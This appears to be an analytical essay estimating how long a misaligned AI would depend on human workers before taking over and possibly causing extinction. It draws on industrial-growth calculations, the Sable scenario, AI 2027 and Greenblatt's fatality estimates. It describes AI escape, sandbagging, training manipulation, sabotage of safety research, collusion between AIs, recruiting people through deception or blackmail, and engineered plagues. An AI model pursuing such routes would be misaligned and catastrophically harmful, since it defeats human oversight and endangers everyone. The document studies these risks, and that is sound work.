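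The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. Its World Energy Outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on data centre growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply. The billion robots would need about 17 times as much additional electricity as data centres are expected to need over those five years.

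An AI with its own factories could build power stations beside them to avoid the queue for grid connections. It would still have to wait for the power stations to produce as much energy as was used to build them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that this would take 1.6 years if the economy ran on today's large solar farms. With those farms, the whole economy could double no faster than about every 17 months.

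Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but making enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil. There is plenty of coal, but Binder sets it aside because burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate. A misaligned AI might not care about the climate, so people's reasons for avoiding coal are weak evidence about how fast its factories could multiply.

Solar power may be able to grow much faster. Today's panels last for decades, which is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder describes a thin plastic solar film that robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. With cheap batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After accounting for the factories that make the system and the time to build them, he estimates that energy production could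 double in about 16 days at the fastest.

This calculation is better evidence for doublings within weeks than fruit flies, because it includes the materials and energy needed. But nobody has made the film on a large scale, and engineers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. The calculation also sets a limit only for energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could slow growth more.

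### Mines and chip factories

Raw materials would not be an obstacle to building the first billion robots, since the car industry already uses enough every year to build that many. Mining accounts for about 1% of output in Binder's data, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect at first.

Copper could become a problem later. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and now averages about 0.5%. If the economy grew tenfold, Binder expects the average to fall to around 0.15%, so each tonne of copper would require about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though motors wound with it would be somewhat larger.

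In a discussion below *The Industrial Explosion*, one author defended its optimism about resources by arguing that raw materials have not stopped growth in the past, so sceptics should explain why they would now. A reader answered that the economy has grown perhaps 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the last 10,000 years, so a shortage would be surprising during the next tenfold increase but much less so during the next thousandfold. This seems right, so past growth is much stronger evidence for the early doublings than for the later ones.

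Chips may run short sooner. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight advanced chips could run about 30 human-level minds. On that basis, a billion robots working at once would need about 270 million chips, roughly 18 times as many as Epoch AI counted in January 2026. But the underlying estimate of the computing power a human-level mind needs spans a factor of 10,000, so the robots could need anywhere from 2.7 million to 27 billion chips.

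A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips would likely be the main bottleneck, though perhaps not until the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for slow construction by starting more factories at once. He conceded that his data might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

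Starting more chip factories helps only if there are machines to equip them, and ASML alone makes the most advanced ones. Another commenter suggested using older types of chip, which would be easier to make in large numbers but would need more electricity for the same work. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that energy constraints would allow chip production on Earth to grow about 100,000-fold.

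### Which delays planning could shorten

Binder estimates how quickly an automated economy could build things. He separates delays that better planning can shorten, such as waiting in a queue, from delays that it can't, such as waiting for concrete to harden.

| Task | What better planning could save | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | All of the wait, if the AI controls the government or has its support | Nothing physical |
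| Building a factory | Cut one or two years to three to six months with robot crews working day and night | Pouring foundations and installing heavy equipment |
| Getting a large transformer | Years spent in a queue of orders | About three months to make it, before any improvement |
| Making advanced chips | Perhaps two-thirds of the present 90 days | Hundreds of steps, one after another |
| Casting concrete parts | Very little | About two weeks for the concrete to harden |
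| Growing cells for medicines | Very little | 30 to 60 days |

A new chip factory produces many faulty chips at first, and even an AI would need repeated runs through its slow production line to fix the causes.

These delays matter more as everything else gets faster. If an economy's equipment produced new equipment at a rate *a*, and new equipment took a time *T* to start working, the growth rate *g* would satisfy *g* = *a*e^(−*gT*). If *a* is 0.8 a year and *T* is one year, the economy doubles every 17 months. If the equipment becomes ten times as productive but still takes a year to install, the doubling time falls only to about five months, compared with one month if there were no delay. Weekly or monthly doublings would therefore require factories that start working within weeks, as well as much better machines.

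The need for experiments would also slow the later stages. Davidson and Hadshar note that some research may not speed up until the industrial explosion is under way, because it needs large physical facilities. Faults in new machines also take time to appear. If robots doubled every month and a bad bearing took a year to fail, there would be about 4,000 times as many robots by the time the first one broke, and most of them might have the same bearing. An AI could test parts under extra strain, build robots that needed to last only a few months, or keep several designs in production so that one mistake didn't disable every robot, but each of these precautions has drawbacks.

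### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated that it would add about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting growth in an economy where machines can do all physical work.

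In standard economic theory, extra machines become less and less useful when there are no extra people to operate them, so lasting growth depends on new ideas. If factories can also build robot workers, growth no longer depends on the size of the population and could become explosive. Binder notes that earlier estimates by the economists Robin Hanson, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also imply very fast growth if automation is complete.

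The main argument against rapid growth is that automation might be incomplete. If production requires many different tasks, the ones that only people can do will hold back the rest. One economic model built on this idea eventually produces explosive growth, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could take on the remaining tasks. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

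That is a good defence of rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the AI would be self-sufficient. If people still do 1–5% of the work, as Timothy B. Lee expects, an industrial explosion could begin long before an AI could kill them without endangering itself.

Another objection is that demand would limit growth. A reader of Binder's series asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy grew so fast. Another reader replied that automated factories on an alien planet could keep expanding whether or not the native animals wanted their products. This reply is more convincing for an AI that has already taken control than for companies with human customers. Before taking control, an AI would need investors or governments to pay for its factories, though an arms race might give them a reason to.

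Regulation and slow adoption could cause further delays. Binder thinks competition between countries would make a lasting ban very hard to maintain, and calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. But those few years could be most of the time people would survive after a superhuman AI arrived.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the one-year figure, which is an estimate of what an automated economy could do if its owners put growth first, not a prediction that they will.

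An AI would need far fewer than a billion robots to replace the people it depends on. On Epoch AI's more optimistic estimates, by the end of 2030 there might be enough robots to do the work of roughly 6 to 19 million people. If the AI needed the work of 75 million people, the number of robots would have to double two to four times. That would take two to four years if the number doubled every year, or six to eleven years if it doubled every three years, provided the robots could do every task.

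## Using people as workers until machines replace them

A superhuman AI that arrived in the next few years would have to wait for enough robots to replace the people it depends on, but could get those people to work for it until then. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a fictional AI, Sable, that uses people this way for about three years.

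### Sable's three years

In a fictional scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, then runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to see which hard mathematical problems it can solve. Sable realizes during the run that it could achieve more by escaping. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version. Because Galvanic will train it further on its own answers, Sable repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have. The engineers unknowingly train these thoughts into the model and release it to business customers days later.

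SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives this timeline. Copies of Sable find one another, steal the model's files from Galvanic and obtain 2,000 chips through theft, fraud or blackmail. They spend two months gathering money and helpers. Some copies pose as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video in job interviews. Others befriend lonely people, run scams or supply criminals with software. A human helper installs robots in a remote barn. Sable also bribes biologists and funds dubious laboratories abroad. After another three months, its main concern is rival AI developers. It sabotages other companies but can't reach some military projects whose computers have no outside connection.

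Those projects might produce a competitor, so Sable wants to weaken humanity. Its data centres would stop working if everyone died, as Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review* (2025), so it designs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. A researcher in San Francisco makes the virus, believing it will cure diseases. People who catch it have a mild cold and about a month later develop, on average, twelve kinds of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of them. Governments use every available chip to run a smaller version of Sable, which designs a separate treatment for each patient.

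Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's people are dead, and nobody objects to AI taking over jobs any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. People are still falling ill a year after that. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself cleverer without changing its goals. It quickly becomes superintelligent and within about a week builds molecular factories, whose successors can double in number every hour.

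By then Sable no longer needs anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. An online supplement to the book, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, mentions botulinum toxin and drones smaller than insects. If Sable didn't kill them deliberately, people would die when waste heat from fusion reactors boiled the oceans, or when solar collectors destroyed the crops.

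Extinction comes a little over three years after Sable leaves the laboratory, but perhaps weeks after it has improved itself, so the speed depends on when Sable counts as superhuman. The shorter timeline requires the same kind of nanotechnology as Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario. If that technology proved impossible or took decades to develop, Sable would have to wait for ordinary robots, power stations and chip factories, and people would go on working for it.

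Yudkowsky and Soares present only humanity's defeat as a real prediction, not these dates. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent at the start. It would then have needed human workers only briefly, if at all.

### Money, lies and threats

Most of the tens of millions of people an AI depends on would not need to know they were working for it. A technician who repairs power lines for an ordinary wage would keep repairing them whether or not the AI in the data centre they supply was misaligned. The AI would need to recruit people specially only for jobs that no normal employer would order, such as making a virus or hiding a server.

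If an AI had to hire its own workforce, paying 30 million people $15,000 a year would cost $450 billion annually, less than half a per cent of the world's economic output. An AI funded only by stolen cryptocurrency couldn't afford that, but one that ran much of the economy could.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes how AIs might recruit human helpers. They could give people profitable inventions, deceive them, blackmail them, or sincerely promise to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. The helpers would buy land and rent servers for an "AI headquarters". Because it would officially be human property, the authorities would find it hard to recognise as a threat. The AIs could also threaten political leaders and company heads. Once the headquarters had weapons and enough human allies, governments might hesitate to attack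 it, as they do with many small countries today.

Payment and promises motivate people only while they expect to live. An AI that planned to kill its workers later would have to hide the plan for as long as it needed them, which could be years. It could instead force people to work, perhaps with armed drones, but forced workers can sabotage their work. If an engineer at a chip factory ruined the chips, the AI may not find out until they were finished months later.

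### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky also argues that AIs wouldn't need to be superhuman to defeat everyone, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing them, if there were enough AIs. He imagines an AI arriving around 2036 that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same number of operations used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

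That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so there might soon be billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The 300 million copies would need the full capacity of about 30 million H100 chips, roughly twice as many as Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. The figure also depends on training taking an enormous amount of computation. If an AI with the same abilities took only 10²⁶ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies. That many experts could commit a great deal of fraud, but they wouldn't rival the world's population, so they would depend much more on their owners giving them extra chips.

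Karnofsky expects people to run AI on a large share of the world's computers, because running more copies would be profitable. He thinks limiting AI to a small share could be even more dangerous, because an AI that escaped would have plenty of spare computers to use and few competitors.

This argument makes an early takeover more plausible, since human-level AIs would presumably arrive before superhuman ones, but it makes a quick extinction less plausible. Hundreds of millions of human-level AI scientists could do a lot of research, but they would probably need more experiments than a superintelligence, and they would depend on human workers for longer.

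### The chances of discovery

Anyone an AI asks to do something strange might report it. If each person has a 1% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that nobody does is 37% when the AI approaches 100 people and about one in 23,000 when it approaches 1,000. The AI could reduce the risk of a report by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces, or by choosing people who are already criminals. A report also has to reach someone who believes it. In the book, the police arrest the researcher who made the virus, and he says an AI suggested it. But his computer's logs contain repeated warnings from the AI against the plan.

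Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it implausible that the plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI, and that intelligence agencies blame all of Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. He is right, especially since 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Investigators of a strange new attack would now have good reason to consider whether an AI was responsible.

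Kraus also points out that people could strengthen the obstacles Sable overcomes. Galvanic could have stopped using Sable when Sable began thinking in a language nobody understood. It could have protected the model's files better, and cheap AI systems could have checked Sable's messages for signs of a plot. Other AIs might also help people resist, and Kraus notes that there could be billions of capable ones by the time a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those AIs to side with one another, because people wouldn't know how to make them loyal.

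In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find another route if people closed one. It might found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. This is a good argument against trusting a single safeguard. But every new route takes time and may involve more people who could notice something, and Sable isn't a superintelligence during the years when it needs human workers.

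### Would people have years to catch it?

Several reviewers complain that the book doesn't justify Sable's sudden jump in ability. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the story relies on a "fast takeoff", a rapid leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain or defend this idea. Many other researchers expect several competing AIs to become more capable over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees.

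Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run an AI company, make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They expect AIs to spend a long time at an intermediate level of power, like Microsoft today, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. People could find and correct problems during that time. Barnett and his colleagues also criticise the book for relying on stories instead of evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

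The complaint about evidence is fair in Sable's case, since a story can't show how likely its events are. But Sable also spends three years at an intermediate level, and people don't correct anything because they never notice. So whether an AI survives this period depends on how well it hides, how carefully people look, and how long the period lasts.

The period in which an AI relies on human workers could last longer than it does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, William MacAskill's best guess is that AI research will speed up only three- to fivefold once AI does all of it, though he gives a 10–20% chance of a much larger acceleration. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he considers high.

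Alexander thinks Sable's hacking and plague are unnecessary, because investors will compete to build automated factories for the AI and companies will gradually hand it the economy. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering sceptics from 2005, who said people would never be so foolish. If Alexander is right, a patient AI could do without most of its secret helpers and would be much less likely to be discovered. But automation would then proceed only as fast as companies found profitable, which may be slower than the AI would like.

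### Killing some workers and keeping others

The plague would also be risky for an AI that still needs people. Killing a tenth of the world's population would mean losing 800 million people, including roughly 500 million of working age, far more than the humanoid robots likely to exist by the end of 2030 could replace. Much of their work would no longer be needed, because the survivors would need about a tenth less food, clothing and transport. The main problem would be losing specialists. If only two people in the world could do a certain job and each had a 10% chance of dying, there would be a 1% chance of losing both. Among 1,000 such jobs, about ten would have nobody left to do them.

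Sable tries to avoid this by deciding who gets treatment. Designing the treatments might not take long, since each patient's genome takes about an hour to analyse. If one chip could analyse a genome in that time, 15 million chips could analyse the genomes of all eight billion people in about three weeks. Making the medicine would be much harder. Drug companies need weeks to make a personal cancer vaccine, and their largest trials have involved only about a thousand patients. If production fell short, far more than a tenth of the population could die, including people Sable meant to keep alive.

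Even the workers the AI saved would be ill, and many would stay at home to look after their families. A power station can probably run without a tenth of its staff, but not with most of them in hospital. Favouring chip engineers would also leave a pattern in the death statistics that somebody might notice.

A mass killing makes most sense for an AI that judges some threat, such as a rival AI or a shutdown, to be worse than losing its human workers. Otherwise, it would do better to keep those workers healthy until machines could replace them.

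### Reasons to kill people after a takeover

Once an AI had secure control, it might have no reason to hurry, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in disagreeing with RAND. How long people lived would depend partly on whether the AI had a reason to get rid of them.

The AI's most urgent reason to kill people would be that they might fight back or build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI would leave clever opponents in a position to attack it. But an AI that controlled the world could disarm people without killing them. According to Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor anyone who owns more than eight advanced chips, and an AI in control could impose a stricter version of that rule on everyone.

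Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that less powerful AIs are more likely to kill many people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also cause many deaths. But less powerful AIs also need human workers more, and Greenblatt notes that sparing people might help an AI keep allies during a transition. An AI might therefore kill the people who threatened it but spare those who ran its power stations.

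Training might also leave an AI actively wanting to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and puts the chance that it causes extinction at about 4%.

People would eventually stop being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that a person working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. But people wouldn't necessarily die as soon as they became useless. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, when cars and tractors were starting to replace them, and still had about three million in 1960. Owners sent many to slaughter, let many others grow old, and bred fewer. If an AI treated people this way, extinction could take a lifetime, and a few people might survive indefinitely if the AI liked having them around.

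### Death as a side effect of industry

An AI that didn't care about people could also kill them by expanding its industry until the Earth was uninhabitable. Waste heat gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Each doubling of carbon dioxide traps about four extra watts per square metre, so four doublings would trap about 8,000 terawatts over the whole Earth and eventually warm it by 10 to 16°C. People now use about 20 terawatts. If an AI's factories ran on fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, they would have to use about 400 times as much energy as people use now to have the same effect.

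That is between eight and nine doublings, which would take about nine years if energy use doubled every year, 26 years if it doubled every three years, and nine months if it doubled every month. The oceans would delay the warming at first, but a few more doublings would produce too much heat for them to do so. If energy use doubled every year, industry would release enough heat to boil the oceans away in about 22 years. Solar power would add much less heat, but the panels would eventually cover the land where people grow food.

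These times are counted from when industry can expand without waiting for people, which could be before or after the takeover. They assume that energy production can keep doubling at the same rate and that the AI does nothing to protect anyone.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain, because it would have billions of years ahead of it and other galaxies to use. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough for it to protect them, although they might survive only in a shelter on a planet whose oceans had boiled.

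The AI might spare people because its training made it care about them a little, or because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive exists and is enough to save them from industrial expansion at about 70%. A commenter on his notes gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little, because developers who managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have succeeded well enough to prevent the takeover. If 15% is right and Greenblatt's other assumptions hold, the 70% falls to about 12%.

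Even a billionth of the reachable universe could contain a great many stars. An AI that always wanted more of something else might not give up those stars for people it cared about only slightly.

Across all causes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so these figures don't show how likely extinction is within a decade. He also counts people as alive if an AI has scanned their brains and runs them as software with their consent, so the chance that no biological humans are left could be higher than 25%.

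Greenblatt's argument is weakest for AIs in a hurry. An AI that cared mainly about the near future might not accept even a month's delay to spare people, and an AI racing others to expand might fall behind if it spared them. So if industry did kill everyone, the most likely reason would be that the AIs were expanding about as fast as they could.

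## AI 2027, a scenario that ends in extinction in 2030

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known timetable for human extinction. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month and then offers two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people survive. In the other, which Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and in 2030 an AI kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

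| Date | What happens in the race ending |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers suspect that its AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises senior American officials. |
| 2028 | America and China open special economic zones that AI runs. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. |
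| 2029 | The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is also misaligned. |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 releases a dozen diseases, and drones kill the survivors. |

In the scenario, extinction comes about two and a half years after superintelligence. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main events, then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. The timetable is a considered guess, so its parts are worth checking against the other evidence.

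### Why people help

Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain, unlike Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which escapes from its developer. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would have few chips, because the leading companies control most of them, and that the AIs still inside those companies would soon overtake it. By staying, Agent-4 gets to design its successor. OpenBrain relies on that successor for its decisions, and the government comes to rely on it too. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for an AI that can't pass its goals on to the next model.

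Agent-5 gains influence by ordinary means. It lobbies, trades favours and gives officials better advice than anyone else can. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. By then the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to support each other against humans.

Both governments waive regulations in the special economic zones to arm faster. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Outside the zones, people get new medicines and a generous basic income. Nearly everyone who helps the AI thinks the work is legal, patriotic or profitable.

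The politics in *AI 2027* change surprisingly fast. In October 2027 the *New York Times* publishes a leaked memo about Agent-4, members of Congress want to stop AI, and European leaders demand a pause. Yet within about a year, both superpowers have handed AI much of their industry and armed forces. Fear of the other side could cause such a reversal, as it has in past wars. But if voters or a few important officials resisted for two years, they would delay the robots by two years, regardless of engineering skill.

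### Why the AI waits

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and far more machinery than it does. Agent-5 wants to spread through space, and starting a few years later would lose it only a tiny share of what it could eventually reach, so it prefers reliability to speed.

By 2029 this reason is much weaker, since everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, asked why a superintelligence would still need two years. Lifland answered that it wants to be extremely confident that its machines can keep going without people. He doesn't feel strongly about the two-year length and said of his team, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing."

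Lifland also found it slightly odd that the AI would be sure of its control over people but unsure of its self-sufficiency. However, an AI might know that no government will ever switch it off and still not know whether its robots can repair a chip factory. It would also risk little by waiting. The risks Lifland mentions are people changing their minds, which he considers extremely unlikely in this situation, and freak events such as an asteroid or a solar flare.

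So the two and a half years are mostly construction time. The extinction also depends on the AI deciding to kill people, and Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. He thinks it could move people to Antarctica without slowing its industry much. When the team wrote the scenario, many members put the chance close to 50%.

### A million robots a month

The scenario reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about one year after the surge begins. Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years of expansion under ordinary managers, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. The scenario's rate is not far above the range they consider plausible, but it is reached two years sooner.

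Denain and Rivière expect output of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million a year within the next year would take a 60-fold increase, with output doubling about every two months, whereas their estimate implies a doubling every six to eight months. In the wartime cases they studied, no product's output grew even fivefold in a year.

Superhuman direction would have to make up the difference in several places:

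- *Gears.* Twelve million humanoids of the design that Denain and Rivière examined need 72 million planetary reducers a year, against about three million that factories make now. They think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 in a surge. The AI would need a 24-fold rise within a year, or a design that uses far fewer of these gears.
- *Hands.* The robots would probably have to manage with simple ones. There is some precedent for this, since the company Physical Intelligence has used better software to do very precise work with basic grippers.
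- *Buildings.* The robots would need about 130 million square feet of factory. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant of three million square feet in Louisville to electric cars. The AI would have to convert about 44 plants of that size at once, beginning in the first weeks of 2028, and have them running at full speed almost as soon as they opened.

Building and running the factories would take fewer than 200,000 people, and the zones waive permits, so neither workers nor permits would be a serious constraint. But even a superintelligence in charge of everything would have to install and test heavy machines, with almost no time to correct mistakes.

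The target is easier to reach if most of the robots aren't humanoids, since what matters is how much work they can do. *AI 2027* describes converted factories making "a variety of robots". Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion. People have also used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. An AI that could guide such machines could do skilled work with hardware much simpler than a humanoid. But arms also need precision gears, and manufacturers made only about 570,000 arms in 2025.

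Making a million useful machines a month by the end of 2028 therefore looks possible only if many of them are simple designs and very little goes wrong. A million humanoids a month seems more plausible by the end of 2030. If the rest of the timetable slipped by the same two years, the attack would come in mid-2032, four and a half years after superintelligence.

### Enough robots to do without people

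If the zones did reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and output then doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at human speed, together they could do the work of about 80 million people on eight-hour shifts. Ajeya Cotra guessed that AI depends on tens of millions of people, so this would be roughly enough to replace them, provided the robots could do every kind of job and didn't wear out quickly.

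Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could trade with people. At first it can buy parts and materials from ordinary companies and take over their old equipment, but this advantage shrinks as the robot economy outgrows those companies. Trade also affects when the AI can attack, because factories that grow quickly by buying human-made parts can't yet run without the people who make them.

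The scenario's account of early 2030 requires much faster growth than one doubling a year. The robot factories of late 2028 would cover only about 12 square kilometres. Even if the mines, power stations and other plants that supported them took up a thousand times as much room, this industry would have to double about eight times in 14 months, or roughly once every seven weeks, to cover just 1% of the ocean by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to accelerate, and doublings that fast may eventually be possible, but nobody has shown that factories could achieve them within two years of superintelligence.

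The doubling time matters because Consensus-1 kills people when it runs out of other places to build. With yearly doublings, it would still have plenty of empty desert and ocean in 2030. It might be able to do without people by then, but it would not yet have the scenario's reason for killing them.

### The attack

Consensus-1 releases its diseases in major cities, and they infect almost everyone without causing symptoms. A chemical spray then activates them, and most people die within hours. People usually hide once others start dying in an epidemic, but in this scenario almost everyone is infected before the deaths begin. A silent disease still needs weeks or months to spread around the world, so a release in mid-2030 might lead to deaths that autumn.

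The spray is harder to deliver than the infection because it can't copy itself. It would have to reach eight billion people, many of them indoors or in remote villages, before they heard about it. With 100 million drones, each would have to reach about 80 people. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, so a fleet of that size is feasible. People who were infected but didn't breathe in the spray would presumably stay well, at least for a while.

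### Drones against the last survivors

In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines." The scenario covers this stage in half a sentence, although RAND thought it would be the hardest for an attacker.

Open country would be the easiest place to search for survivors. A drone that flies at 50 kilometres an hour and watches a strip 200 metres wide can search 10 square kilometres in an hour. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so a million drones could search it all in under 14 hours of flying each. Small drones can usually fly for only about half an hour on a battery, so the AI would need charging points nearly everywhere, and it would be more likely to run short of those than of drones.

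People would also hide. Suppose that 800,000 survived, or one person in ten thousand. If each search found 90% of those who were left, six searches would leave about one person alive. If each found only half, it would take 20. At one search a month, six searches would take six months and 20 would take almost two years. It could take much longer, because anyone the drones missed five times would probably have an unusually good hiding place.

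In forests, cameras above the trees can't see the ground well. A drone could fly under the canopy, but only slowly and with a narrow view. If each drone searched a tenth of a square kilometre per hour, a million drones would each have to fly for about 55 hours to cover the Amazon rainforest. Some of the people who live there have avoided outsiders for generations, and they would hear the drones coming.

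People in bunkers need air, and vents and warm exhaust can reveal their location. Switzerland has shelters for nearly its whole population, but the authorities know where they are, and so would an AI that had run the government for two years. It could also search builders' invoices and old satellite photographs. Small drones couldn't break through a thick door, but they could call in a bomb or a digging machine. A secret bunker would be a much harder target. Ten people could live for five years on about nine tonnes of dried food if they had their own water and air supply.

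Satellites can already find large ships at sea, which have to come into port for fuel and food anyway. Nuclear submarines make their own air and water and usually carry enough food to stay underwater for about three months. Waiting for them to surface would be risky for an AI, because some carry missiles that could destroy its data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest using a few thousand undersea drones to find and follow them. Finding a quiet submarine in the open ocean is very difficult, but following one from its port should be easier, and Consensus-1 would have had months to do it.

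Mid-2030 is winter in Antarctica. Around a thousand people would be at research stations that almost no aircraft can reach for months, and most would have arrived before the diseases were released. Darkness and cold would hinder small drones, whose batteries work badly at low temperatures. But the stations' locations are well known, so an AI could send larger aircraft or wait until spring.

Nobody has ever attempted a search like this. The war in Ukraine gives mixed evidence on a much smaller scale. Drones have made it extremely dangerous to move in the open near the front, yet soldiers have held dugouts there for months. An AI with a hundred million drones and no opposing army would do far better than either army has. It could plausibly kill nearly all the survivors within weeks, but the last few might live into 2031 or well beyond.

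One reader of Kokotajlo's discussion of the scenario argued that an AI could ignore anyone who stayed underground for decades, because they couldn't build anything dangerous without revealing themselves. That is probably right about the danger to the AI, but humanity would not be extinct while those people were alive.

### Buterin's defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument but disputes its last step. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

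He lists several ways to stop airborne diseases. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. Automatic tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, so they could stay away from others. Sensors would read the genetic material in the environment and warn of unfamiliar viruses, which ordinary PCR tests can't do because they detect only known sequences. New treatments, which communities could make locally, would strengthen people's immune systems.

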